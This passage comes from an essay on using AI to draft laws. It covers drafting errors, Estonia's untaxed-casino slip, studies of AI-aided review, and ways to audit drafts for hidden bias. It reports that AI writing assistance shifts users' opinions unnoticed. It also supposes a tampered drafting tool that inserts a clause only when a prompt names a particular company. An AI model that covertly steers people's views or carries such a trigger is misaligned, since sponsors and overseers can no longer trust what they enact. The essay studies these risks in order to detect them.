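| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

If Burke counted requests the same way both times, the rush was over within two months, and demand then ran slightly below the previous Congress's. AI tools improved and spread throughout 2025, so a surge caused by AI should have grown instead of fading. A more ordinary explanation is that the Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses, and members wanted their bills ready while the bills had a chance of passing.

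But the totals don't rule out an effect from AI either, because the same number of requests can contain much more work. Burke didn't attribute the growth to AI in 2025 testimony, and the load was rising long before ChatGPT. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, which ended about five weeks after ChatGPT's release. To isolate the effect of AI, the office would have to log which requests arrive as finished text, whether AI wrote it, and how many hours each request takes.

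Those hours come from a small group of people. Between 2018 and April 2025, the share of the office's lawyers with at least 30 years' service fell from 19% to 9%. Burke described a "training bottleneck", in which the experts in an area of law also have to train everyone new to it. Repairing a chatbot's draft leaves them less time to teach others how to draft.

A bill can also pass through the office without any legal review. By April 2025 Burke had set up a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and don't want advice. This is a sensible way to ration scarce time, but the resulting bill presumably looks like any other, so a member may wrongly assume that a lawyer has reviewed it.

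### Three mistakes and their causes

People familiar with the office gave Politico three examples of problems in AI-drafted bills. Better models would fix some of them much more fully than others.

Wade Ballou's example, the choice between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant, is mostly a problem of missing context. A model can't learn from the tax code whether the sponsor wants to help people who owe no tax. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how the House used to handle such choices. Members and specialist staff first settled the concept of a tax bill. Ward Hussey, the main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, then grilled the staff on alternatives and consequences before he and a colleague wrote any statutory language.

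In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require legislative text before it met to work on a bill. Outside groups supplied more of the proposals, and text could be written before the policy was settled. Human staff were therefore getting these choices wrong decades before chatbots, which make it even easier to skip Hussey's questions.

A definition of "State" that covers only the 50 states can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Many federal statutes expressly include DC in the definition, so a capable model ought to flag the omission, but only the sponsor can decide whether this programme should cover DC or give tribes their own share. The mistake is hard to see because the sentence reads well and nothing in it points to the people it leaves out. Williams calls this an error of omission, and argues that a reviewer can find one only by redoing the work.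 That seems a little too strong for familiar omissions, since a drafting office can check every draft against a list that includes DC, the territories and the tribes.

Wrong references to existing law mostly result from the limits of the model's ability or from what the user has given it to read. A federal bill often consists of orders to strike certain words from an older statute and insert others, so a wrong section number can amend the wrong provision or nothing at all. The numbering confuses people too. The rules on what Medicare pays doctors appear both as section 1848 of the Social Security Act and as section 1395w–4 of title 42 of the US Code. A bill changing them has to amend the Act, because Congress has never enacted title 42 as law. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called incorrect references "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of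 bugs into our legal system".

AI models have particular trouble with amended laws. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. They did well on established contract principles, but on newer changes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, their rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7%. This is probably because decades of writing about the old rule outweighed a few years of writing about the new one, since the amendments are too old for recent models to have missed them in training. If so, giving the model the current text should prevent many of these errors.

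Ordinary software can catch many wrong references as well. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change the US Code, and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. Roll Call (2019) reported that a witness told a House committee the tool, then available only to the drafting office, was "about 90 percent there" and that staff had to check its output. It can expose a reference to a paragraph that doesn't exist, and a reader who sees each change in place may notice one that has landed in the wrong paragraph. But the software can't detect that a bill fails to provide the credit its sponsor wanted.

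### Tests on neighbouring tasks

Ballou predicted that AI "is going to miss those nuances". He left the office in 2024, and models have improved a lot since, so tests would be better evidence than his experience. Two recent tests measure skills close to drafting, but not drafting itself.

Karen Donfried, who directs the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee in June 2026 that the service had tested six models on about 1,000 bills to see whether they could write its bill summaries. Less than 3% of the results met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The testing took two years, so some of the models must have been well out of date by the end. Donfried was also asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and the staff to run them. The service planned to test ChatGPT, Claude and three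 other products in the budget year that began in October. Extracts from the Committee on House Administration show that her staff had also broken the job into steps and were considering AI for a more modest one, telling analysts which bills were heading for a vote.

The results were much better in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which had six models explain the reasons for 15 changes to Romanian law. Another language model scored the explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5, all from 2025, averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for closeness in meaning, and the other three averaged between 3.75 and 4. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-chat scored lower on factual alignment, at 4.09 and 4.25.

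Both results can be right. A text can nearly match a human's in meaning and still get a date wrong, and a wrong date is enough to fail a summary that Congress relies on. Statutes need the stricter standard. A direct test would be to give current models and trained drafters the same instructions and the existing law, then have other drafters grade the bills without knowing who wrote them.

### Estonia's gambling tax

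Models may be more useful as reviewers than as drafters, and the best-known example comes from Estonia. In December 2025 its parliament, the Riigikogu, amended the remote gambling tax to lower the rate from 6% to 4% by 2029, in half-point steps starting in 2026. But the wording for 2026 mentioned games of skill and left out games of chance, so online casinos owed no tax. The mistake cost around €2 million a month, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, an article on the case.

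The text had passed ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the president's office, and some of them apparently caught the error. Tanel Tein, a leading MP on the bill, said that a Finance Ministry comment in September had added the term "skill games", a correction in November took it out, and the version for the second reading put it back (ERR News, *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*). Aivar Kokk, the finance committee member who alerted the press in January, said the issue had already come up in committee (SoloAzar, *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed*, 2026). If they are right, the reviewers found the mistake and then lost the correction. Comparing the final text with the November version would have shown that the term was back.

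AI was not involved until after the story was in the news. Luukas Ilves, formerly the government's chief information officer, gave the existing law and the amendment to Claude and Gemini and asked whether there were inconsistencies. "Both of them immediately found the problem," he recalled. This shows that ordinary commercial models could have caught the mistake in December if anyone had asked. But Ilves tested only one bill, and he already knew it contained an error.

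The error was also fairly easy for a machine to find, because the bill was inconsistent. Its provisions for later years did mention games of chance, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*. If the drafters had left games of chance out for every year, the bill would have looked consistent, and a model would have needed information about the tax's purpose to find the error.

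Ilves then spent three or four hours building a checker, Apsakaleidja, that runs every draft bill submitted to the Riigikogu through an AI model. Officials told him they had already used it to find and correct new slips in bills they were working on, which is better evidence than his first experiment. Ilves calls the tool a rough beta. It reads the bills but not the laws they amend, and he admits some of its "high risk" warnings are "very pedantic".

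Too many false alarms can make a checker useless. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 bills contain a costly slip, and the checker flags 90% of those and 20% of the sound ones. It raises 18 true alarms and 196 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. An official who has read eleven pedantic warnings may ignore the next one. Still, checking 214 warnings is much less work than rereading 1,000 bills, and well worth doing for €2 million a month.

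After the whole chain of reviewers missed the error, Tein and the finance minister blamed officials, although the MPs who voted for the text had the final say over it. The Riigikogu's administrative office dismissed a long-serving adviser. Its director said the error triggered the dismissal but other circumstances from the disciplinary proceedings also counted, according to SBC News (2026). The adviser called the mistake "terrible" and planned to appeal, according to SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* (2026).

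### What experiments on legal review show

In the spring of 2026 the known evidence on human review was mostly anecdotes like these. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) then counted how many errors people catch with and without AI, though in court files rather than draft laws. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can order payment without a trial, but its staff are supposed to check first that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements.

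An audit of real cases in Los Angeles found that human reviewers can miss errors even without AI. Court lawyers spend an average of about four minutes on a case, in which they must verify more than a dozen requirements across some 55 pages. The court granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have stopped them.

For the experiment, 66 law students took an 80-minute training course and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the reviews came from students working alone, and half from students who saw an AI model's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file that they could check. The students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster.

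Aided students caught 17 of 18 requests for more money than the original complaint allowed, while unaided students caught 11. The aided students did no better on defects in the evidence for the debtor's address, catching 12 of 19 to the unaided students' 13. Both groups missed three of the six gaps in the chain of ownership of a debt. These numbers are small, and the scoring somewhat favoured the faster group on defective files, because any requirement a student left unfinished counted as satisfied. A student who ran out of time was therefore scored as having missed the defect.

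The study also checked for automation bias by finding cases where the AI was wrong, the aided student accepted its answer and an unaided student got it right. This happened on several of the requirements, though aided students caught most of the AI's mistakes. That's encouraging, but the students had fresh training, a fixed list of requirements and a quotation next to each recommendation, which a reviewer of a draft law usually lacks. Nobody has a complete list of what could be wrong with a zoning ordinance, for example. A reviewer who reads one draft at a time also can't see a systematic slant that shows only across many drafts.

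How a tool presents its work seems to matter a good deal. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on wrong answers when given free-form explanations and less when given evidence they could check. In another experiment, with 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. These results suggest that a council should ask for a draft with sources marked for each clause before asking for a polished explanation.

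Experience with AI errors matters too, though the evidence is weaker. In the survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had come across invented citations said they checked AI output more often. The students were describing their own behaviour, and careful students may simply notice more fakes. But if people do learn to check by coming across errors, better models could make reviewers less careful, because fewer of them will have seen the errors.

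### When checking costs as much as the work

Jordan Ascher argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that federal agencies shouldn't use a model's output when checking it would take at least as much effort as doing the work themselves. For example, if a model concludes that a rule is consistent with one particular court decision, a lawyer can check by reading the decision. But if it concludes that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent, the lawyer has to search for cases the model missed, which means doing all the research again.

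Ascher is unsure whether AI summaries of public comments pass this test. An agency may receive thousands of comments and must respond to the significant ones. To find out whether a summary missed one, staff might have to read every comment. Ascher suggests trying the model on the comments from an old rule and comparing its summary with the one the agency wrote at the time. This trial would take a lot of work once but could reduce the work of each later check.

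For Ascher, the rule also means that agencies should generate no more text than their staff can properly evaluate, and should add senior reviewers where a mistake would affect the substance of a regulation. The Transportation Department's plan to produce drafts in minutes while its legal staff shrinks seems very hard to reconcile with this.

The rule wasn't designed for a problem that arises in Congress, where one office saves the time and another does the checking. Suppose a bill would take the drafting office ten hours to write from scratch. A member's aide produces one with Claude in half an hour, and the office spends twelve hours repairing it. The House has lost two and a half hours, but the aide got a bill quickly and has good reason to do it again. A limit on AI use has to apply to the person who writes the prompt, or make that person do more of the checking.

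One could also object that the rule compares only effort. If a model's draft takes ten hours to check, and a person would need ten hours to write a worse one, the agency should probably use the model. Ascher might reply that staff under pressure won't spend ten hours checking. A tired reviewer can approve a draft without reading it, but someone writing one has to think about it at least a little.

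### What can be put right afterwards

Some errors will get through any review. Courts can correct an obvious slip in a statute, but they're strict about what counts as obvious. In 1993 the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not repealed a provision on banks selling insurance, although misplaced quotation marks made it look that way. In 2004 the clumsy grammar of a bankruptcy provision suggested that Congress had dropped some words by mistake, but the Court left the repair to Congress because the remaining words had a plain meaning. English judges can correct a statute only if they are sure what the provision was meant to do, that it fails to do so because of a drafting mistake, and what Parliament would in substance have enacted otherwise.

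Judges are most willing to correct obvious errors, which language models rarely make. A judge can correct a wrong section number if only one other section would make sense. A judge probably can't add DC to a definition of "State" that omits it, since Congress could have meant to omit it. A judge certainly can't replace a deduction with the credit the sponsor wanted, because the deduction works as written.

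The legislature can always pass an amending act, and Estonia approved its correction in February 2026, only about two months after the original vote, according to SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026). The repair was still incomplete. Some gambling companies offered to keep paying in the meantime, but the Finance Ministry said voluntary contributions couldn't legally count as tax. In August, Prime Minister Kristen Michal said the government had made up some of the missing money and still had to find the rest so that culture wouldn't suffer, SBC News (2026) reported.

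The US Congress can be much slower to fix a mistake. In its December 2017 tax law, it accidentally left certain building improvements out of a 15-year write-off period, so shops and restaurants had to spread the cost over 39 years. Both parties knew it was a mistake, but Congress didn't correct it until March 2020. Amending a law also takes a majority that wants the change, and people who profit from an error may lobby to keep it.

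Regulations get an extra check, because anyone with a sufficient stake can ask a court to review the agency's reasoning. The court asks whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and drew a rational connection between the evidence and its choice. This can expose a rule that nobody thought through, even if every cross-reference in it is right. Court review is much less useful for catching a small drafting error in a well-reasoned rule, but the agency can often fix such an error itself by publishing a correction in the Federal Register.

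Court review catches errors only if somebody sues, and it comes after the rule has been issued. Judges hold the agency to the reasons it gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't supply better ones in court. An agency that let a model write its reasons may have to make the decision again from the beginning if a court finds them inadequate.

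## Can hidden bias in a draft be found

A draft can be free of errors and still favour one side. Suppose a housing bill must assign the burden of proof when a landlord and a departing tenant disagree about whether a scratch on the floor is new. A legislature could reasonably put that burden on either. If the sponsor's prompt doesn't specify which and the model's draft puts the burden on tenants, a reviewer who checks the bill against existing law will find no error.

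Drafting bias is a systematic tilt in wording or default rules that favours some people or outcomes and that nobody with authority chose. A single bill that burdens tenants is poor evidence of it, because a model that burdened landlords and tenants equally often would still produce such a bill half the time. Any tilt would show up only across many drafts, and a reviewer usually sees just one.

A clause that somebody planted deliberately, hoping nobody will notice, is a separate problem. Schneier and Sanders worry about microlegislation of this kind. The clause needs to appear in only one draft, the one that passes, so an auditor who counts clauses across many drafts may never see it.

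### Where a tilt comes from

Landlords or their lawyers probably wrote most of the leases in a model's training text. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tests how well models supply terms missing from a contract, and it suggests what happens when a prompt gives little detail. When the models had only a contract's title, their answers seemed to reflect what people generally expect of such contracts, so their accuracy on an unusual artist's contract was barely above chance. A town with unusual needs can therefore expect the usual clause unless its prompt explains those needs.

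The vendor's tuning can also add bias. Companies train their models partly to give answers that people rate highly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reviews earlier research and names this training as the likely cause of the left-of-centre answers many researchers have found. In that research, models started near the political centre and moved left with tuning, and their opinions shifted towards those of higher-income liberals.

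The documents a user supplies contain other people's choices. Kingsland's data centre rules began as DeKalb County's proposal, so a preference of DeKalb's planners could become law in Kingsland without anyone there considering it.

Users can also lead the model without meaning to. A prompt for a bill "to protect landlords from false claims" already suggests who should bear the burden of proof. Much weaker hints might also affect the draft. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) investigates whether ChatGPT's answers differ with the user's inferred political orientation, and a model could guess that orientation from a sponsor's name or district at the top of a prompt.

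The cause of the bias determines who can fix it. A user can quickly reword a prompt or find a better source document, but only the vendor can change the tuning.

### The ocean-treaty chatbot

An early study found examples that seem to come from several of these causes at once. For *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking*, Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot to answer questions about the United Nations treaty on marine life in the high seas. The UN adopted the treaty in June 2023, after almost two decades of argument between richer and poorer countries. For each question, the chatbot searched documents from the last negotiating session, including earlier drafts, delegates' proposals and news bulletins, for the passages closest in meaning. It then sent GPT-3.5 the question and up to about 2,250 words of those passages.

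The team asked the chatbot whether equity was a foundational concept of the treaty. It answered yes and placed equity in the preamble, but the word appears only once, in Article 7. Ziegler and colleagues suspect the model was repeating its training text, which includes many corporate websites that praise equity.

The team blames the supplied documents for another answer. Even when asked for developing countries' perspective, the chatbot answered that the treaty had prioritised sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources. Most negotiators from those countries would disagree. But diplomats avoid writing down their complaints (a bitter dispute is recorded as a "robust exchange"), and poorer countries have fewer staff to publish their side, so the complaints were mostly missing from the files. When the team asked specifically what Pacific island states had proposed, the answer included some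 of their demands.

The wording of a question could also reverse the answer. The chatbot defended the treaty's process for environmental impact assessments when the team called it a UN failure and asked for its shortcomings, but listed several of developing countries' criticisms when asked for them politely. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Ascher's warning about agreeable models, and it suggests that a leading prompt can push a draft in either direction.

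The study is useful mainly for showing where to look for bias, and it has clear limits as evidence. Ziegler and colleagues chose the examples by hand to illustrate problems and did not count how often the problems occurred. Their explanations are mostly informed guesses. For example, the search may have retrieved different passages for the two questions about impact assessments, so the cause could be the search, the model or both. Sending the model the same passages each time would have separated the two. The team also tried GPT-4 and thought the problems persisted, but a 2023 chatbot that answers questions is weak evidence about how a 2026 model drafts clauses.

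### What newer studies have measured

Researchers have since measured bias, although mostly by asking models for opinions or votes rather than drafts. Barmettler gave 66 models the questions that Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice website, puts to candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the national parliament. The models agreed most with the left and least with the right. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official information on 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. One refused almost every time. The other eight were mostly closest to the centre parties. Their questionnaire answers did not predict which way their votes leaned, though eight models are too few to say much about that.

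Two of the models had a bias that a left–right scale would miss. Grok's answer was no on 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral's on 40, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. If a model had the same bias when drafting, it would tend to leave the existing rule in place, which favors the people who already benefit from it.

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used real votes in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, a few months before Barmettler wrote that earlier researchers had relied only on abstract questionnaires. They put 15,765 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments to a set of older and mostly small models. The models tended to be left-leaning or centrist and showed a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties.

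Voting on a motion is a different task from writing one, so a model that would vote for a higher minimum wage may still draft a lease the way a landlord's lawyer would. Tests of drafting are much rarer than tests of voting. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) covers 162 legal tasks of six types, such as spotting the issue in a dispute and interpreting a text, but none of the six types is drafting.

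Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, tested drafting. They had four small, cheap models write 22 kinds of clause for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments, and aimed each prompt at one of 34 ways a clause can fail. They graded the nearly 8,900 resulting clauses from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (highly dangerous), based on each clause's worst feature. Level 4 clauses, which are seriously defective and may be unenforceable, made up 27.2% of the consumer clauses, 22.0% of the business ones and 19.3% of the government ones.

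The main weakness of the consumer contracts was that they pushed too much risk onto the consumer, through broad disclaimers, weak remedies and rights for the company to change the terms on its own. In one example, the customer agreed that the provider was not responsible for "any losses arising from service usage". Models that look left of centre on a questionnaire can therefore still favour the seller in a contract, so a council can't use a model's politics to predict which way its clauses will lean.

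These percentages are a poor guide to everyday drafting because the prompts were designed to target weak points. A clause requested on the provider's behalf should also favour the provider to some extent. Three models did most of the grading, and people reviewed about a tenth of the clauses. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both a grader and one of the four drafters, but it doesn't seem to have gained from grading itself, since it had the highest share of risky clauses.

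### Why the user may not notice

A sponsor's review may not remove bias from an AI draft. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion. An AI model then wrote a version from the same person's rating, notes or paragraph, which the person could edit to match their view. They made edits only 23% of the time, and most were tiny. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

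About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. They rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale in the AI versions, and the writers' confidence 7.8 points higher. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their opinions look more extreme. In follow-up studies, warning writers about the distortion changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred, and telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help. The team reduced the distortion by generating several versions and using a trained scoring model to choose among them, but writers liked the results less.

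Statutes differ from opinion paragraphs, and a bill's sponsor has more at stake than a paid volunteer. But the sponsor is also less likely to notice a change, because many sponsors have no view on details such as the burden of proof for scratched floors. These writers knew their own views on the subject and still let the changes through.

People who check a draft for bias may pick up that bias from it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people, some of whom wrote about social media with an assistant that researchers had biased for or against it. Those people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they shared its opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports two later experiments with more than 2,500 people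 on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people writing with AI suggestions stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones on the screen. This makes the definition of drafting bias harder to apply. Rosário never asked for the billing waiver in his water-meter law, but he read it, liked it and kept it. Someone with authority did choose it in the end, and Rosário would have sincerely defended it to an auditor who interviewed him.

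People also readily accept new terms that a model proposes. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the pairs, a model then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a better deal, which replaced the first only if both agreed. The proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms, which the participants' own agreements almost never contained. Both sides accepted 87% of the time and were happier with the result than the other pairs. Yang and Nyarko count this as a gain, and it probably was. But the sale was fictional and they asked participants right afterwards, so participants could have mistaken a term that would cost the seller money a year later for an improvement.

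### Counting clauses over many drafts

Since one draft can't reveal a tilt and its reader may come to agree with it, an auditor has to produce more drafts. The procedure is simple enough for a drafting office to run itself:

1. Fix everything that could change the text, including the model version, its settings, the supplied documents and the wording of the prompt.
2. Write down in advance which clauses to look for and how to recognise each.
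3. Generate every draft in a new conversation, so that no earlier answer affects it.
4. Have people mark the clauses without knowing which prompt produced which draft.
5. Count.

Ascher recommends repeated prompting to reveal when an answer is uncertain. An auditor checking drafts for bias wants a rate, such as how often they burden tenants, and that rate means little without a baseline.

The cleanest comparison changes one fact that should make no difference, such as the sponsor's name or party. The usual way to detect this kind of bias, as Chen and colleagues describe it, is to swap the names in a prompt, keep the rest of the text the same and compare the outputs. For the housing bill, an auditor would send the same instructions 50 times on behalf of one sponsor and 50 times on behalf of another.

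Suppose, to use invented figures, that the clause burdening tenants appears in 34 of the 50 drafts for the first sponsor and 20 of the 50 for the second. The rates are 68% and 40%, so the difference is 28 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is

√(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 50 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.096

or 9.6 points. The difference is nearly three standard errors from zero, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 47 points. If the sponsor's identity really made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in 200 tries.

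That is good evidence that the name in the prompt affects this clause. The size of the effect is still very uncertain, and the test doesn't show whether 68%, 40% or some other rate is neutral. It also covers only two names. The auditor would need to test several sponsors from each party to conclude anything about parties.

The result is weaker if the auditor checked 20 clauses and reported this one because it stood out. On average, one in 20 clauses will pass the usual 5% test by luck. A common correction divides the 5% by 20 to get a limit of 0.25%, and this result, with a probability of about 0.5%, is above that limit. The auditor should then generate a fresh set of drafts and count only this clause.

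A real gap can also have an innocent explanation. If the first sponsor is known for landlord bills, the model may have drafted what that sponsor would probably want, as a good aide would. But an aide can mention the assumption to the sponsor, who can correct it. If the model's assumption goes into the bill without comment, nobody with authority has chosen it.

Rare clauses take many more drafts to find. If a clause has a 1% chance of appearing in each draft, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 drafts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, so an auditor who generated 50 drafts would probably miss it.

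| How often the clause appears | Chance of seeing it in 50 drafts | Drafts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of drafts | 92% | 59 |
| 1% of drafts | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% of drafts | 5% | 2,995 |

Models can write 299 drafts cheaply, but people have to read them. The auditor also has to recognise the clause, which is hard if nobody has thought of it before. And the figures hold only if every draft has the same chance of containing the clause. Somebody who tampered with a drafting tool could make a clause appear only when the prompt names a particular company or county, and no number of drafts from prompts without that name would reveal it.

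### Comparing with other models and with older texts

Sending the same prompt to several vendors' models can show that one of them is unusual. In Narayanan and Singh's test, 14.7% of the consumer clauses from GPT-5.4 Nano were at the two worst levels, compared with 32.9% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Agreement between models is much less reassuring, because they may share a bias. On the Swiss questionnaire, leading models from different families agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did (92.3% against 88.6%), and the country a model came from made no measurable difference. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and never found two of them distorting a paragraph significantly in opposite directions. A panel of models could therefore unanimously approve a slanted clause.

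Older texts written by people provide a more independent comparison. The auditor collects statutes on the same subject from similar places, lists the choices in each one, and checks how often the same choices appear in the model's drafts. If 30% of existing statutes burdened tenants and 68% of the drafts did (again invented figures), the model would be doing more than copying current law. Software can do some of the reading. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a method that splits a standard contract into its key concepts and uses a language model to decide whether another contract contains each of them.

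But human precedents aren't neutral either. If landlords' lobbyists shaped the existing statutes, a model that copied them would pass the test, while one that treated both sides equally would look biased towards tenants.

Researchers who measure political slant have the same difficulty. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses two reference texts, one left-wing and one right-wing, and grades an answer from 1 to 5 by where it falls between them. An auditor could do the same for leases, with a landlords' association's model lease at one end and a tenants' union's at the other. Readers could then see what the draft was measured against. But if the union published a more demanding lease, the midpoint would move and the same draft would be graded as more favorable to landlords.

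Barmettler's two measures gave different results for the same models, and the models' answers also varied with the language of the question. Mistral's model gave the same vote in all four Swiss national languages on only half of the referendums, while GPT-5.4 did so on 98%. A bilingual legislature that audits its drafting tool in only one language could miss a bias in the other and enact it.

No statistical method will settle what the neutral rule on scratched floors is, because people disagree about it for political reasons. An audit can still show the sponsor that the model made a choice, how often it makes the same one, and how that compares with what other legislatures have done. The sponsor, who should have made the choice in the first place, can then make it.

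### Working out who gains

Another approach examines the consequences of the actual draft, without considering others the model might have written. The auditor applies a clause to a range of hypothetical people and situations, then changes the clause and applies it again.

Suppose 1,000 tenants in a town move out each year, and each has a $400 dispute with their landlord. In 300 of these disputes, neither side has photographs or any other proof, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. A few words placing that burden on tenants rather than landlords would look procedural, but they would shift $120,000 a year from tenants to landlords.

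This simple sum assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. Landlords who bore the burden would start taking photographs, and fewer disputes would lack proof. A better simulation has to include such reactions. Language models can now simulate the people involved, but this brings back the problem of bias. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares the views of simulated Swiss lawmakers with views drawn from the real lawmakers' speeches. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing SVP. One suggested reason is that right-leaning speakers more often describe the world than say what they want done about it, which makes their support or opposition harder to read. An audit that relied on these simulated lawmakers to predict objections would miss more of the right's than the left's.

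### Searching for loopholes

The most promising method for finding a planted clause is to look for ways to exploit the text. This can work whether somebody planted the loophole or left it in by accident, because the auditor only needs to find out what the words allow.

The best-developed version is for tax law. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), by a team of lawyers and computer scientists, describes Shelter Check, a project that aims to let researchers, tax officials, Congress and courts find tax-avoidance schemes before accountants and tax lawyers do. An auditor gives a model the legal text, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, such as an artificial loss, and asks for steps that reach the goal. An expert checks whether the scheme works. If it does, the legislature can close the gap, ideally before it votes.

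*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models on 36 known American tax schemes, two of which exploited flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax law. An expert needed at least nine hours to write up each scheme. Given only the law, the circumstances and the goals, OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully workable scheme in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 in 7.

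One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A fund shared by several investors buys two linked bets, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. In a hypothetical example, a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it sells the losing bet at a $100 loss, and can claim $90 of that loss. The other investors then put in more money until the taxpayer's share is 10%. The fund sells the winning bet at a $100 gain, and the taxpayer reports $10 of it. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer has a net loss of $80 to deduct.

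These models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme could no longer work, then asked the models whether it was still potentially viable. Claude 4 answered yes for 20, Gemini 2.5 for 14 and o3 for 12. All three models rejected all 36 when asked whether the broken schemes were correct, but this isn't a real test result, because the team had rewritten the broken steps until the models did so. The models' grades for new schemes also matched an expert's poorly. Newer models should do better on all of this. Until somebody shows that they do, a search can be expected to produce many false alarms, which tax lawyers who often charge more than $1,000 an hour would have to check.

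In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) translate legal rules into computer code, let simulated taxpayers try out combinations of actions, and flag the unusually profitable ones. The code applies the rules exactly, so the search can't return a scheme that the rules forbid. But the translation is expensive and may introduce mistakes of its own.

Tax law suits this kind of search because success can be measured numerically. For a zoning ordinance, someone has to define what counts as abuse. The method also finds only loopholes that serve a goal the auditor thought to include. An auditor who has never heard of a company may think a clause that favours it is harmless.

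### Tracing one clause

Unlike the other methods, a provenance record can link the audit to the draft that became law. The auditor uses it to find where the suspicious clause first appeared. If the clause was already in a supplied document, the auditor can read that document and ask who wrote it. If the clause first appeared in the model's output, as new clauses did in a draft extradition treaty, the auditor can rerun the prompt without the documents, then try a neutral prompt, and see when the clause disappears. If it never does, the cause is probably the training text or the vendor's tuning. If the clause first appeared in an aide's later edit, the model did not introduce it.

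Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts partly for this reason, and thinks agencies should ask models to set out competing views by default, which could help prevent bias as well as reveal it. But prompts can be confidential for good reasons, and an auditor without them has to guess what they were. The guess may be badly wrong, because a small change of wording switched the ocean-treaty chatbot from defending a process to criticising it. Somebody planting a clause can also write it outside the recorded system and paste it in, so that the system records the paste but not the reason for it.

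To tell whether a bias came from training or from later tuning, somebody has to look inside the model or compare it with the version before tuning. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in a model's internal calculations that separates Republican from Democratic text. Comparing the positions of one text from each party along this direction correctly identifies which is which about 94% of the time. Shifting the model's calculations along it changed the politics of what the model wrote. An auditor could use such a direction to check whether a neutral-looking prompt for a bill starts the model off leaning toward one party. This requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of most leading models don't give to outsiders. There is also no reason to expect a direction found in partisan tweets to reveal a bias toward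 landlords or tenants.

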